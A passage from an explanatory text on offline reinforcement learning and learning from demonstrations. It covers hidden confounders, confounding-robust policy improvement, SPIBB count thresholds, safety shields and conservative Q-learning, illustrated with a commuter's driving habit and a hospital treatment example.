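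The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This rules out the driver who is perfectly bad at getting what they want. It works well for random slips but badly for consistent mistakes, because the more reliably someone repeats a mistake, the more strongly it counts as a preference. For the driver who slows on 90% of passes, the assumption implies that slowing is better by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units of value. At 99%, the difference is about 4.6.

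Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the immediate future, and infer the bias and the preferences together. This method can recognise only the kinds of mistake the researchers have modelled, so they would have to model an old habit at one junction separately.

D-REX adds the assumption that noise makes performance worse. This excludes the perfectly perverse driver in the fifth row, whose performance noise would improve, and the driver who wants nothing, for whom no run is better than another. But it fits the third row, since noise takes the driver away from exactly what the recordings show. In practice, D-REX can do better than the demonstrator only because its neural network tends to learn something broader than "repeat the recordings", though the rankings don't require it to.

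Other evidence can also help, given some assumption that connects it to what the driver wants. If the council cuts down the hedge and the driver stops slowing, the hedge was probably the reason, assuming the driver is roughly sensible. Asking the driver is quicker, but speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to the answer too. The person asking has to assume that the driver is honest and knows their own reasons. Most people would accept those assumptions about a commuter, although people can forget why they started a habit.

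The stranger rows of the table therefore pose little problem in practice. The first two are harder to tell apart because both describe an ordinary, decent driver. They differ in whether something behind the hedge makes slowing worthwhile, which depends on the road as much as on the driver's mind, so a learner that knew the driver's goal exactly could still get this wrong.

### A reason missing from the records

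Medicine has a well-developed theory of this problem because doctors routinely act on things they do not write down. A *hidden confounder* is something that influences both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the records.

Suppose a hospital has 100 robust patients and 100 frail ones, and their records look alike. A treatment raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90% among robust patients but lowers it from 60% to 30% among frail ones. The doctor can see who is frail and treats only the robust patients.

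A learner that has only the records finds 100 treated patients, of whom 90 recovered, and 100 untreated patients, of whom 60 recovered. It concludes that treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 90%. The true results are these:

| Policy | Robust patients who recover | Frail patients who recover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats only the robust | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| Treat nobody | 70 | 60 | 65% |
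| Clone treats half at random | 80 | 45 | 62.5% |
| Treat everyone | 90 | 30 | 60% |

The apparent improvement is the worst policy in the table, but copying the doctor also does badly. The clone treats patients as often as the doctor does but has no information about frailty, so it treats each patient with probability 0.5. Its results are worse than treating nobody and 12.5 percentage points worse than the doctor's. Declining to improve on the doctor therefore protects patients only if the doctor keeps making the decisions.

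More records of this kind would not help, because two million patients instead of 200 would give the same 90% and 60%, with less random error. A second hospital could produce the same records if all its patients were alike, 90% recovered with treatment and 60% without it, and the doctor decided by tossing a coin. Treating everyone there, unlike at the first hospital, would give 90% recovery. No calculation on the records can distinguish the two hospitals, so none can recommend the right policy for both. A rule that allows changes only where there are enough records would allow treating everyone in either hospital, because each has plenty of records of both treated and untreated patients.

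The same problem arises at the junction if the driver stays at full speed only after seeing that the driveway is clear. Every recorded pass at full speed will then be safe, however many there are, and a model will wrongly predict that speed does no harm there.

A randomised trial would expose the error because it would assign treatment regardless of frailty. Recovery rates would be 60% with treatment and 65% without it. But the best policy anyone could learn from the trial and these records would be to treat nobody, and its recovery rate would still be ten points below the doctor's. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) makes the general point that even a large, perfectly run experiment does not guarantee a rule that outperforms people who know more than the experiment recorded.

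*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the well-known case of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that the therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. Women on the therapy had 40–50% less heart disease in the observational study, but in the trial heart disease became so much more common among women on the therapy that the researchers stopped the trial early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

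### Limiting how much the records can hide

When a trial is impossible, one can still ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kallus and Zhou based a method for learning policies on this question.

The method starts from the odds of treatment, meaning the chance of receiving it divided by the chance of not receiving it. The records give these odds for patients with the same recorded details. The method assumes that unrecorded facts raise or lower a particular patient's odds by at most a factor of Γ, so Γ = 1 means they have no effect. In the hospital example, the doctor treats half the patients, so the recorded odds are 1. With Γ = 2, a patient's true chance of treatment could be anywhere from one in three to two in three.

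This could make the promised 90% recovery rate too high. Ten treated patients failed to recover. In the worst case, the doctor was avoiding patients like them, so their odds of treatment were only 1/Γ. For each of the ten, there were then Γ similar untreated patients who would also have failed to recover with treatment. If all 200 patients were treated, 10 × (1 + Γ) of them would therefore fail to recover.

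| Γ | Patients who could fail if everyone is treated | Guaranteed recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 85% |
| 3 | 40 | 80% |
| 4 | 50 | 75% |

At Γ = 4, the guarantee falls to 75%, the doctor's own recovery rate. The records are then consistent with a treatment that does nothing. In that case, 150 patients would recover with or without treatment, and the doctor treats 90 of them. The other 50 would not recover either way, and the doctor treats 10 of them. For anyone who thinks hidden facts could shift the odds by more than a factor of 4, these records don't prove that treating everyone is safe.

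Kallus and Zhou compare each candidate policy with a baseline, such as treating nobody. A policy's *regret* here is how much worse it does than the baseline. The method finds the largest regret each candidate could have under any hidden influence that Γ allows, and picks the candidate for which this is smallest. The baseline's own regret is zero, so if it is among the candidates, the method departs from it only for a policy that does better in every case Γ allows. A limited number of records also adds random error. More data reduces this error but not the uncertainty due to Γ.

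An analyst who doesn't compare policies with a baseline may choose one that could do worse than the doctor. Suppose the analyst sets no limit on Γ and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Treating everyone guarantees only the 90 recoveries among the treated, or 45%, and treating nobody guarantees only the 60 among the untreated, or 30%. The analyst would treat everyone, although 75% of the patients in the records recovered under the doctor's decisions.

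The method's weakness is that the analyst must choose Γ and cannot estimate it from the records. The doctor in the example always treats robust patients and never treats frail ones, so the true odds of treatment are infinite for one group and zero for the other, and no finite Γ covers them. An analyst who chose Γ = 3 would calculate a guaranteed recovery rate of 80%, but the actual rate would be 60%. The method's baseline is also limited to recorded information. In this hospital, the cautious baseline would be to treat nobody, which is safer than treating everyone but worse than leaving the decisions to the doctor.

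Kallus and Zhou tested the method on partly simulated data built from the hormone therapy studies. They trained policies on the observational data and checked them against the randomised trial. With realistic confounding, ordinary policy learning did harm, while their method could improve on the baseline under a variety of assumed treatment effects. Because the data were partly simulated, the results don't show which women should receive the therapy.

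Later work tightened the bounds. A bound is *sharp* if no tighter one would be valid. A looser bound also allows for situations inconsistent with the records, so it can block safe changes. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the sharp bound, which avoids an unstable step in the older method's search for the worst case. Their estimator also has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased one, so it makes better use of limited data. They extended the approach to improving on a baseline.

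Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also found the older bound on improvement too conservative and replaced it with a sharp one. Their results for two American programmes show that allowing for hidden reasons can lead to more intervention as well as less. For a job-training programme, a standard method recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for more hidden influence, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but low previous earnings. Head Start, which serves young children from poor families, would have enrolled nobody under the standard method, while theirs gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less educated mothers.

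Jin and colleagues suggest choosing the limit by leaving out each recorded factor in turn, measuring how far the estimated odds of treatment move, and assuming that the hidden factor is about as influential. This bases the limit on data, but it fails if the hidden factor matters more than any recorded one, as frailty does in the hospital example.

Bounds widen quickly when there are many decisions in a row. If hidden facts can change the probability of each choice by up to a factor of 2, the probability of a sequence of ten choices could be off by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. That assumption may hold for a patient's social background, but it would not hold for unrecorded fatigue after each dose. *Sharp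 Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) computes the range of outcomes for treatments with several stages by working backwards from the last decision, and chooses the rule with the best worst case.

### Using the demonstrator's intention

If the doctor knows something the records lack, the simplest remedy may be to ask what the doctor intends to do. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, treat the answer as one more piece of information about the patient. In their example, a doctor is deciding whether to send someone to intensive care, and the algorithm receives the doctor's answer to "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient?" before it makes a recommendation.

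For a choice between two actions, they derive the rule that the algorithm should keep the doctor's choice unless giving *everyone* the opposite action would lead to a better average than the doctor achieves. In the hospital example, the doctor's average is 75%. When the doctor intends to treat, the comparison is with treating nobody, which gives 65%, and when the doctor intends not to treat, it is with treating everyone, which gives 60%. Both are lower than 75%, so the algorithm should follow the doctor every time.

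We can use an average over all patients to decide what to do for some of them, because treating nobody changes nothing for the patients whom the doctor would have left untreated anyway. The whole drop in recoveries from 75% to 65%, or 20 patients out of 200, must therefore come from the 100 whom the doctor would have treated. Their recoveries fall from 90 to 70, so the doctor was right to treat them.

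The rule can also show that a doctor is wrong. Suppose another doctor sees frailty equally well but believes that frail patients need the treatment most, and treats only them. Then 70 robust and 30 frail patients recover, or 50% overall. Treating everyone and treating nobody both give better results, so the algorithm should do the opposite of what this doctor intends for every patient, which raises the recovery rate to 75%. The doctor's intention is still useful to the algorithm because it reveals who is frail.

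If the averages are correct, the combined rule does at least as well as both the doctor alone and the best algorithm that uses only the records. If there is no hidden confounder, the doctor's intention adds nothing and the combined rule is the same as that algorithm. So if adding the intention improves the results, that is a sign that the records are missing something important.

However, the doctor's own records cannot supply the averages for treating everyone and treating nobody. Stensrud and colleagues propose getting them from a randomised trial, or from a natural source of variation that affects who gets treatment without otherwise affecting recovery. The rule also assumes that doctors state what they would really have done.

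That assumption becomes harder to maintain when there are many decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that people have little reason to think carefully about a choice that an algorithm may override, and that their answers may become unreliable once it has contradicted them repeatedly. They propose letting the human decide at first and handing over to the algorithm when that becomes worthwhile for the particular patient. Early on, the doctor may notice frailty or side effects that nobody has recorded. Later, the records include the patient's response to treatment, which gives the algorithm more information. The best rule of this form does at least as well as either the human or the algorithm alone, because the possible rules include never handing over and handing over immediately.

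They cite a 1998 trial of anticoagulant drugs as a practical precedent. For 79% of the patients assigned to computer dosing, doctors chose the doses for the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for them to trust it. Blood-clotting measurements stayed closer to the target in the computer-dosing group than in the group dosed by doctors throughout. The trial did not compare this arrangement with computer dosing from the first day, so it cannot show how much the doctors' early decisions contributed.

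Finding the best moment to hand over also takes data that an ordinary trial and doctors' records don't provide, even together. One design that works lets patients follow their doctor's decisions and moves randomly chosen patients into a trial at each stage. With three successive yes-or-no decisions and no other patient information, it needs 15 groups, compared with 8 in a standard trial.

Someone with access to the missing information also has to be present for each new case. A doctor on the ward can say what they intend to do for the next patient, but a driverless car trained on the commuter's recordings has no driver who can see past the hedge.

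## Changing behaviour only where there is enough data

Even if the recordings include everything the demonstrator reacted to, they may contain too few examples. Two good outcomes are almost no evidence about an action, but a program that learns only from the recordings may treat them as conclusive. One family of methods therefore counts how often each action occurs in each state and departs from the demonstrator only where the count is high enough.

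### The safe policy improvement problem

The learner receives a fixed dataset that the baseline policy π_b collected. Write ρ(π) for a policy's expected return from the starting state in the true environment, which the learner does not know. The task is to produce a policy π such that

P(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the margin and δ the failure probability. Returning the baseline unchanged always meets this condition. The difficulty is to gain something while still meeting it.

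The obvious approach is to build a model of the environment from observed frequencies and compute the best policy for that model. If an action led from one state to another 30 times out of 40, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.75. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found that this fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even with very large datasets. The baseline policy that generated their data took some actions so rarely that the records contained them only once or twice. If one of those attempts happened to go well, the model contained a shortcut that did not exist in the real environment, and the computed policy tried to use it.

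A stricter approach is to look for a policy that stays within the margin in every environment statistically compatible with the records. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Laroche and colleagues replaced the search with a simple rule called SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping").

### One SPIBB update

SPIBB works as follows.

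1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Where the count is below a threshold, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

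Step 4 is necessary because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards, including the parts it copies from the baseline.

Suppose a state has three actions and the threshold is 10:

| Action | Count | Baseline | New policy if A looks better than B | New policy if B looks better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

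C keeps its 0.2 however good or bad its three outcomes were. The other 0.8 goes entirely to A or to B, even if their estimated values are almost equal.

SPIBB can move probability only between actions that both reach the threshold. For the commuter who always slows at the junction, keeping speed has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB keeps the habit. The less consistent driver keeps speed on 10% of passes, so 200 recorded passes of a hedged junction would include about 20 at full speed, most likely without a collision. The protection in this case depends on how high the threshold is. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB would probably estimate that keeping speed is better and do it every time.

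### How much data the proof requires

Laroche and colleagues start from an existing theorem that gives a number of visits that is enough if *every* state-action pair reaches it. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return.

1. After n visits to a pair, the estimated probabilities of the next states are off by at most e = √((2/n) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) in total. With probability 1 − δ, this holds for all pairs at once.
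2. An error of that size can recur at every step. With discounting, a run has an effective length of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a policy's estimated value can be wrong by up to eV/(1 − γ).
3. Comparing two policies involves two such errors, which gives a margin of 2eV/(1 − γ).

Solving for n gives the threshold:

n = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ).

A small problem might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1, a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The fraction is then 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so the threshold is about 8.2 million visits for each state-action pair. The records would need at least 820 million steps for all 100 pairs to reach it.

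The margin and the length of the task account for most of the required visits. Halving the margin multiplies the requirement by four, whereas cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% adds only 9%. Each extra state adds about 220,000 required visits per pair, because the term 2^S allows for actions that could lead to any state.

SPIBB's own theorem allows some pairs to fall below the threshold, but its error term is twice as large. For the same margin, it requires about 33 million visits wherever the policy changes, before counting any improvement in the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues suspect the extra factor is an artefact of the proof, but they have not shown this.

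A better proof can lower the threshold without changing the algorithm. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) break each event with many outcomes into a chain of yes-or-no events. For an action that can lead to states X, Y or Z, the first event is whether it leads to X, and if it doesn't, the second is whether it leads to Y or Z. This removes the 2^S term, so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states and a failure probability of 0.1, this change and a sharper estimate of each yes-or-no probability reduce the threshold about tenfold, but it is still over 10 million visits per state-action pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

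### Thresholds of 5 to 100

Researchers therefore treat the threshold as a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100 in a five-by-five grid, the same size as the problem above. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, 10% to each side, and 5% backwards. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.95, these returns correspond to reaching the goal in roughly 18 and 10 steps.

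They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs, trained a policy on each with every method, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. They reported both the average result and the mean of the worst 1% of repetitions, which shows how a method performs when the dataset is unlucky.

In that worst 1%, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline almost everywhere. It did slightly worse only when the threshold was low and the dataset had just 10 runs. Higher thresholds made it more conservative, but with a threshold of 20 it still came close to the best policy on large datasets. Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average but did far worse than it in the worst 1%. A method that planned for the worst plausible environment did worse still, because it stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

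The theorem cannot explain SPIBB's success. Its error term is about 57 at a threshold of 100 and about 256 at a threshold of 5. Returns in this grid lie between 0 and 1, so any policy would satisfy either bound. The bounds are this loose because the formula must hold for the worst environment with 25 states and 4 actions, and this grid is much easier than that. The experiment is good evidence that even a low threshold removes the worst errors of ordinary learning, those caused by actions seen once or twice. It provides little evidence about rare disasters, since nothing in the grid happens only once in 1,000 attempts, as a collision at a hedged junction does.

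Laroche and colleagues could also compare thresholds by testing each trained policy in the true environment. Someone with only the records must choose a threshold without that test, or use a method such as high-confidence policy improvement, which estimates from the records how well a trained policy would perform.

How much restraint helps also depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated environments with a poor, highly random baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With a baseline close to the best policy, where changes can bring little improvement but do a lot of harm, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

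### Lowering the probability of rare actions but not raising it

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant of SPIBB that may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. In the three-action example, suppose C's three outcomes were bad and its estimated value is the lowest. The original rule keeps C at 0.2, while the variant sets it to zero and gives the better of A and B a probability of 1. If C instead has the highest estimated value, both rules keep it at 0.2.

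The safety proof no longer applies to the variant, because three bad outcomes may have been bad luck. The variant still did better than the original in most tests, and it was usually safer in its worst 1% of runs. This is probably because a competent baseline seldom takes bad actions, so a low count is itself weak evidence against an action. When a random policy collected the data instead, a low count was no longer evidence against an action, and the original rule did slightly better.

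Lowering the probability of an action can be risky. A driver might stop completely at the junction on 3 of 55 passes, each time after hearing a bicycle bell that the camera did not record. Those stops take time and show no benefit in the recordings, so the variant would remove them. The original rule would still stop on about 5% of passes, but at random rather than when the bell rings. Neither result is good, but the variant also removes any sign that the driver had a reason to stop.

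### Soft thresholds and a correction

A hard threshold treats an action with 9 visits very differently from one with 10. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced it with an error budget for each state. A new policy may change any action's probability, but each change has a price that rises as the count falls:

Σ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The error e shrinks with the square root of the count. Up to a constant factor, it is 0.16 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.58 for C. Moving probability from B to A uses 0.16 + 0.29 = 0.45 of the error budget per unit, so a budget of 0.1 allows a move of 0.22. Moving it from A to C uses 0.74 per unit, so the same budget allows a move of only 0.14. The policy can now choose C slightly more often, which a hard threshold would prevent, but it can no longer abandon B altogether.

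Nadjahi and colleagues reported better results than with hard thresholds and described their algorithms as provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this description is wrong. The proof for the full algorithms assumes that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ, on average, from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the records contain 100 visits to a state whose only action leads to one of two final states with equal probability. Each final state then has about 50 visits, so its uncertainty is about 1.41 times as large. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 1.05. In the randomly generated environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout when the discount factor was above 0.6.

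Nadjahi and colleagues' other theorem, for policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state, also needed correction. Its proof applied an inequality for averages of independent observations to values calculated from an estimated model. The corrected version uses the average return observed after each recorded action and requires those returns to be independent. It bounds the loss by εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible absolute return.

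Scholl and colleagues built an algorithm that satisfies the corrected theorem and tested it on a benchmark called Wet Chicken. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline scored 29.5 and the best possible policy scores 43.1. They set ε so that the guarantee allowed a loss of 8 points, a margin for which a hard threshold would need roughly two million visits per pair. These were the results in the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions:

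| Recorded steps | Guaranteed score | Score in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.5 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 30.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

An error formula that accounts for how much the returns vary raised the last figure to 35.4. The guarantee only had to hold in 99% of repetitions but held in all of them, which suggests that it is too loose. A million steps is still a lot of data for a gain of three to six points on a problem with 25 states.

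When settings were tuned for performance instead of a useful guarantee, the best member of the SPIBB family was a version of the soft rule that has no proven guarantee and counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The same asymmetry helped with hard thresholds. Scholl and colleagues also compared the family with methods that reduce the estimated value of uncertain actions. Those methods tended to do better on average, but restricting the policy generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

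### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probabilities, which are available if the baseline is a program but not if it is a doctor or a driver. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the same records. If the demonstrator took an action on 6 of 20 visits to a state, the estimate is 0.3.

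They proved that this adds a limited amount to the possible loss. For m recorded runs and rewards of at most R per step, the addition is

2R/(1 − γ) × √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2m)),

and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. For the 25-state problem with R = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the addition is about 5 after 10,000 runs, again more than the largest possible return. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs. The experiments were much more encouraging than the bound, as they were for SPIBB itself. Simão and colleagues report little loss of performance compared with knowing the baseline exactly.

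The demonstrator's behaviour cannot be estimated from data in states it never visited, so Simão and colleagues give every action there the same probability. The estimated baseline therefore picks actions at random in those states, whereas a known baseline, such as a conventional controller, still acts as it was designed to.

### Getting more from the same records

Since the learner cannot collect more data, later work has used knowledge of the environment's structure. In a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds together the counts of all pairs known to share the same probabilities, even if the probabilities themselves are unknown. Ten pairs with 12 visits each then count as having 120 each, which may take all of them past the threshold.

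The second technique needs no data. It compares the best possible outcome of an action with the worst possible outcome of the best alternative plan. In one example, an action leads to a total of at most about −180 even with perfect luck, while another plan guarantees at least 0, so the learner can drop the action whatever the probabilities are.

With a threshold of 200, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a gridworld and in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors. Dropping hopeless actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in two other tasks, but had no effect in the remaining three. A more exact way of finding such actions was impractical. One solver took six hours to check a single action in the gridworld, and another had not finished after twelve.

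Pooling also means that one wrong estimate can make the policy go wrong in many states at once. In three of the tasks, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed the problem while keeping the savings. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the permitted margin, but in the taxi simulation that margin was about 2,895 points.

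The assumption that probabilities are shared must also be correct. If an engineer declared that all junctions are alike, nine hundred safe passes at open junctions would count as evidence for keeping speed past a hedge, and the threshold would offer no protection at the hedge.

### When no state ever repeats

Two camera images are never exactly the same, so counting only exact matches would give every state a count of 0 or 1, and SPIBB would copy the baseline everywhere. To depart from the baseline at all, the learner needs a rule for which states are similar enough to count together.

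Laroche and colleagues based the count on distance in a simulated helicopter task, where a state consists of a position and a velocity. A recorded use of the same action in a state at distance d from the current one adds 1 − d to the count, or nothing if d is more than 1. Records at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 give a count of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.4. They combined these counts with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Without a threshold, the network did much worse than the baseline on average. With any threshold of 1 or more, it beat the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs.

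They chose this task because distance is a sensible measure of similarity there, which is less true for images. At the roadworks, the temporary red light covers only a few pixels, so by pixel distance the scene is very close to hundreds of ordinary passes. The count for driving on would be high, and the learner would treat an unfamiliar state as familiar. A learned measure of similarity may do better, but only if the network has learned from other data that red lights matter.

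The guarantees above do not carry over to this setting, because they all assume a finite list of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves related results for states that a neural network represents. The guarantee depends on how well the network predicts the next state and the reward, and the method keeps each new policy close to the last one. But the agent collects new data by acting in the environment as it learns, so the results do not help a learner that has only recordings and must not experiment.

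### When the baseline itself is dangerous

SPIBB falls back on the baseline in states where records are scarce, and the baseline may be at its worst in those states. If the records include few skids, for example, SPIBB would copy the driver's clumsy correction. The guarantee would still hold, because it only requires SPIBB to do about as well as the demonstrator.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this with a *shield*, a filter that removes actions that are too risky. An engineer must first list the unsafe states, the goal states and the possible transitions. The method then has four steps.

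1. Use the counts to calculate a range for the probability of each possible transition.
2. For each action, find the highest chance of failing to reach the goal safely that these ranges allow, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Forbid the action if that chance exceeds a limit θ.
4. Remove forbidden actions from the baseline as well, share their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB from there.

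If the shield forbids C in the earlier example, the baseline probabilities of A, B and C become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SPIBB then assigns probability 1 to the better of A and B.

When an action has a low count, SPIBB copies the demonstrator, whereas a shield forbids the action if it could lead somewhere unsafe. Suppose each range has to be correct with probability 0.999. After 3 visits, the range still covers every probability from 0 to 1. An action that could lead straight to an unsafe state but never has would need about 95 visits to be allowed under a limit of θ = 0.2, and about 38,000 under a limit of θ = 0.01.

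Galesloot and colleagues tested shields on four benchmarks with 1,000 repetitions each. The gains were largest with small datasets. In a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs, whatever the size of the dataset. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

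The limit θ applies to each state separately and excludes risks already taken. If a policy takes three allowed actions in a row that each carry a 20% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The safety guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the method allows the least risky action and any others nearly as safe. In a state with no records, where every action could lead to a listed danger, all the actions may look equally risky, in which case the shield does not distinguish between them.

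## Using rewards with pessimistic estimates

SPIBB counts records to decide where a policy may change, then uses the rewards. Pessimistic methods combine the two steps. They estimate how good each action is, lower the estimate where there is little data, and pick the action with the highest resulting estimate.

### Why fixed records favour overrated actions

Suppose ten actions all succeed half the time, and the records contain four attempts at each. Some actions will look better than others by chance. The probability that at least one succeeded all four times is 48%. If a learner picks the action with the highest observed success rate, that rate will be about 0.86 on average, although the action's true rate is 0.5. The overestimate grows with more actions to choose from and fewer attempts at each.

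In tasks with many steps, these errors build up. Most methods learn an *action value*, written Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the standard method, repeatedly moves Q(s,a) towards the recorded reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. An overestimate in the next state raises the value of the action that led there, and then the value of the action before that. If taking the maximum adds 0.01 at every step and γ is 0.95, the total overestimate approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

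A neural network also returns a value for actions that nobody tried. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the network learns only from recorded actions, but the update uses its values for whichever actions the new policy prefers. A program that could practise would try an overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but a program limited to a fixed set of records keeps the error. At the commuter's junction, the network's value for keeping speed would be extrapolated, perhaps from open roads where speed saved time.

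### Subtracting a penalty for thin evidence

The simplest remedy is to judge each action by its average minus a penalty that shrinks as the count grows. Statisticians call the result a *lower confidence bound*. Suppose the demonstrator's usual action succeeded in 70% of 400 trials, a rival succeeded in 80%, and the penalty is 1/√n for n trials:

| Action | Average | Trials | Penalty | Lower estimate |
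|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's action | 0.70 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Rival, early | 0.80 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rival, later | 0.80 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

After four trials the rival loses, and after 100 with the same average it wins. The change comes at 45 trials.

Unlike a count threshold, this rule accounts for how bad the familiar action is. If the demonstrator's action succeeded in only 20% of its 400 trials, its lower estimate would be 0.15, and the rule would select the rival after four trials. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would keep the rival's probability the same as the demonstrator's.

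For outcomes between 0 and 1, the average of n independent trials has at most a 13.5% chance of exceeding the true value by more than 1/√n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires a penalty of 1.86/√n. With this larger penalty, the rival would still win after 100 trials, but only by 0.614 to 0.607.

If every average lies within its penalty of the true value, the demonstrator's action is worth at most 0.75. The action the rule picks has a lower estimate of at least 0.65, so its true value is also at least 0.65. The loss is at most 0.10, twice the penalty on the demonstrator's action, however many poorly tested alternatives there are. Pessimism therefore requires plenty of data on only one good action.

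*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) made this precise with a coverage number, C*. To find C*, divide how often each state-action pair occurs under the best policy by how often it occurs in the records, and take the largest result. If the records come from the best policy, C* is 1. If there is only one state and the best action makes up a quarter of the records, C* is 4. For a single repeated decision with N records, the pessimistic rule's expected loss is on the order of √(C*/N), which is 0.1 for C* = 4 and N = 400.

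Copying can do better than the pessimistic rule guarantees. Suppose the demonstrator chooses the best action 70% of the time and there are 100 records. The chance that the best action is not the most common one is at most about one in 6,000, so someone who knows that the demonstrator is usually right should choose the most common action and ignore the rewards. The pessimistic rule's bound is 0.12. But the advantage of copying depends on knowing that the demonstrator is right more than half the time. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that when there are at least two kinds of situation, pessimism achieves the best possible rate for every C*, even when C* is unknown. The loss falls in proportion to 1/N for nearly expert records and 1/√N for mixed ones. Their result for tasks with many steps is almost as strong.

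In such tasks, the method subtracts the penalty from the reward at every update, so even a well-tested action loses value if it leads to states with few records.

The penalty must also reflect how bad the outcome could be. At the junction, outcomes range from no delay to a collision that counts as 10,000 seconds, so the simple penalty is 10,000/√n seconds. Even if every full-speed pass went well, it would take 25 million of them for the penalty to fall to the two seconds lost by slowing. Formulas that use the observed variation in outcomes require far fewer, and one standard version allows full speed after about 43,000 safe passes, at 95% confidence. The commuter's records contain no full-speed passes, so the AI would keep the habit of slowing under either formula, though neither protects against a hidden confounder.

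### Conservative Q-learning

Counts are of little use when every camera image is different. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues therefore put the pessimism into the network's training loss. Their method, *conservative Q-learning* or CQL, adds a term to the usual squared error. For each recorded state, a common version of this term is

α × (ln Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q of the recorded actions),

where the sum runs over all possible actions and α sets the strength. The first part is close to the highest value in the state, so reducing it pushes down whichever actions look best. The second part pushes the recorded actions back up.

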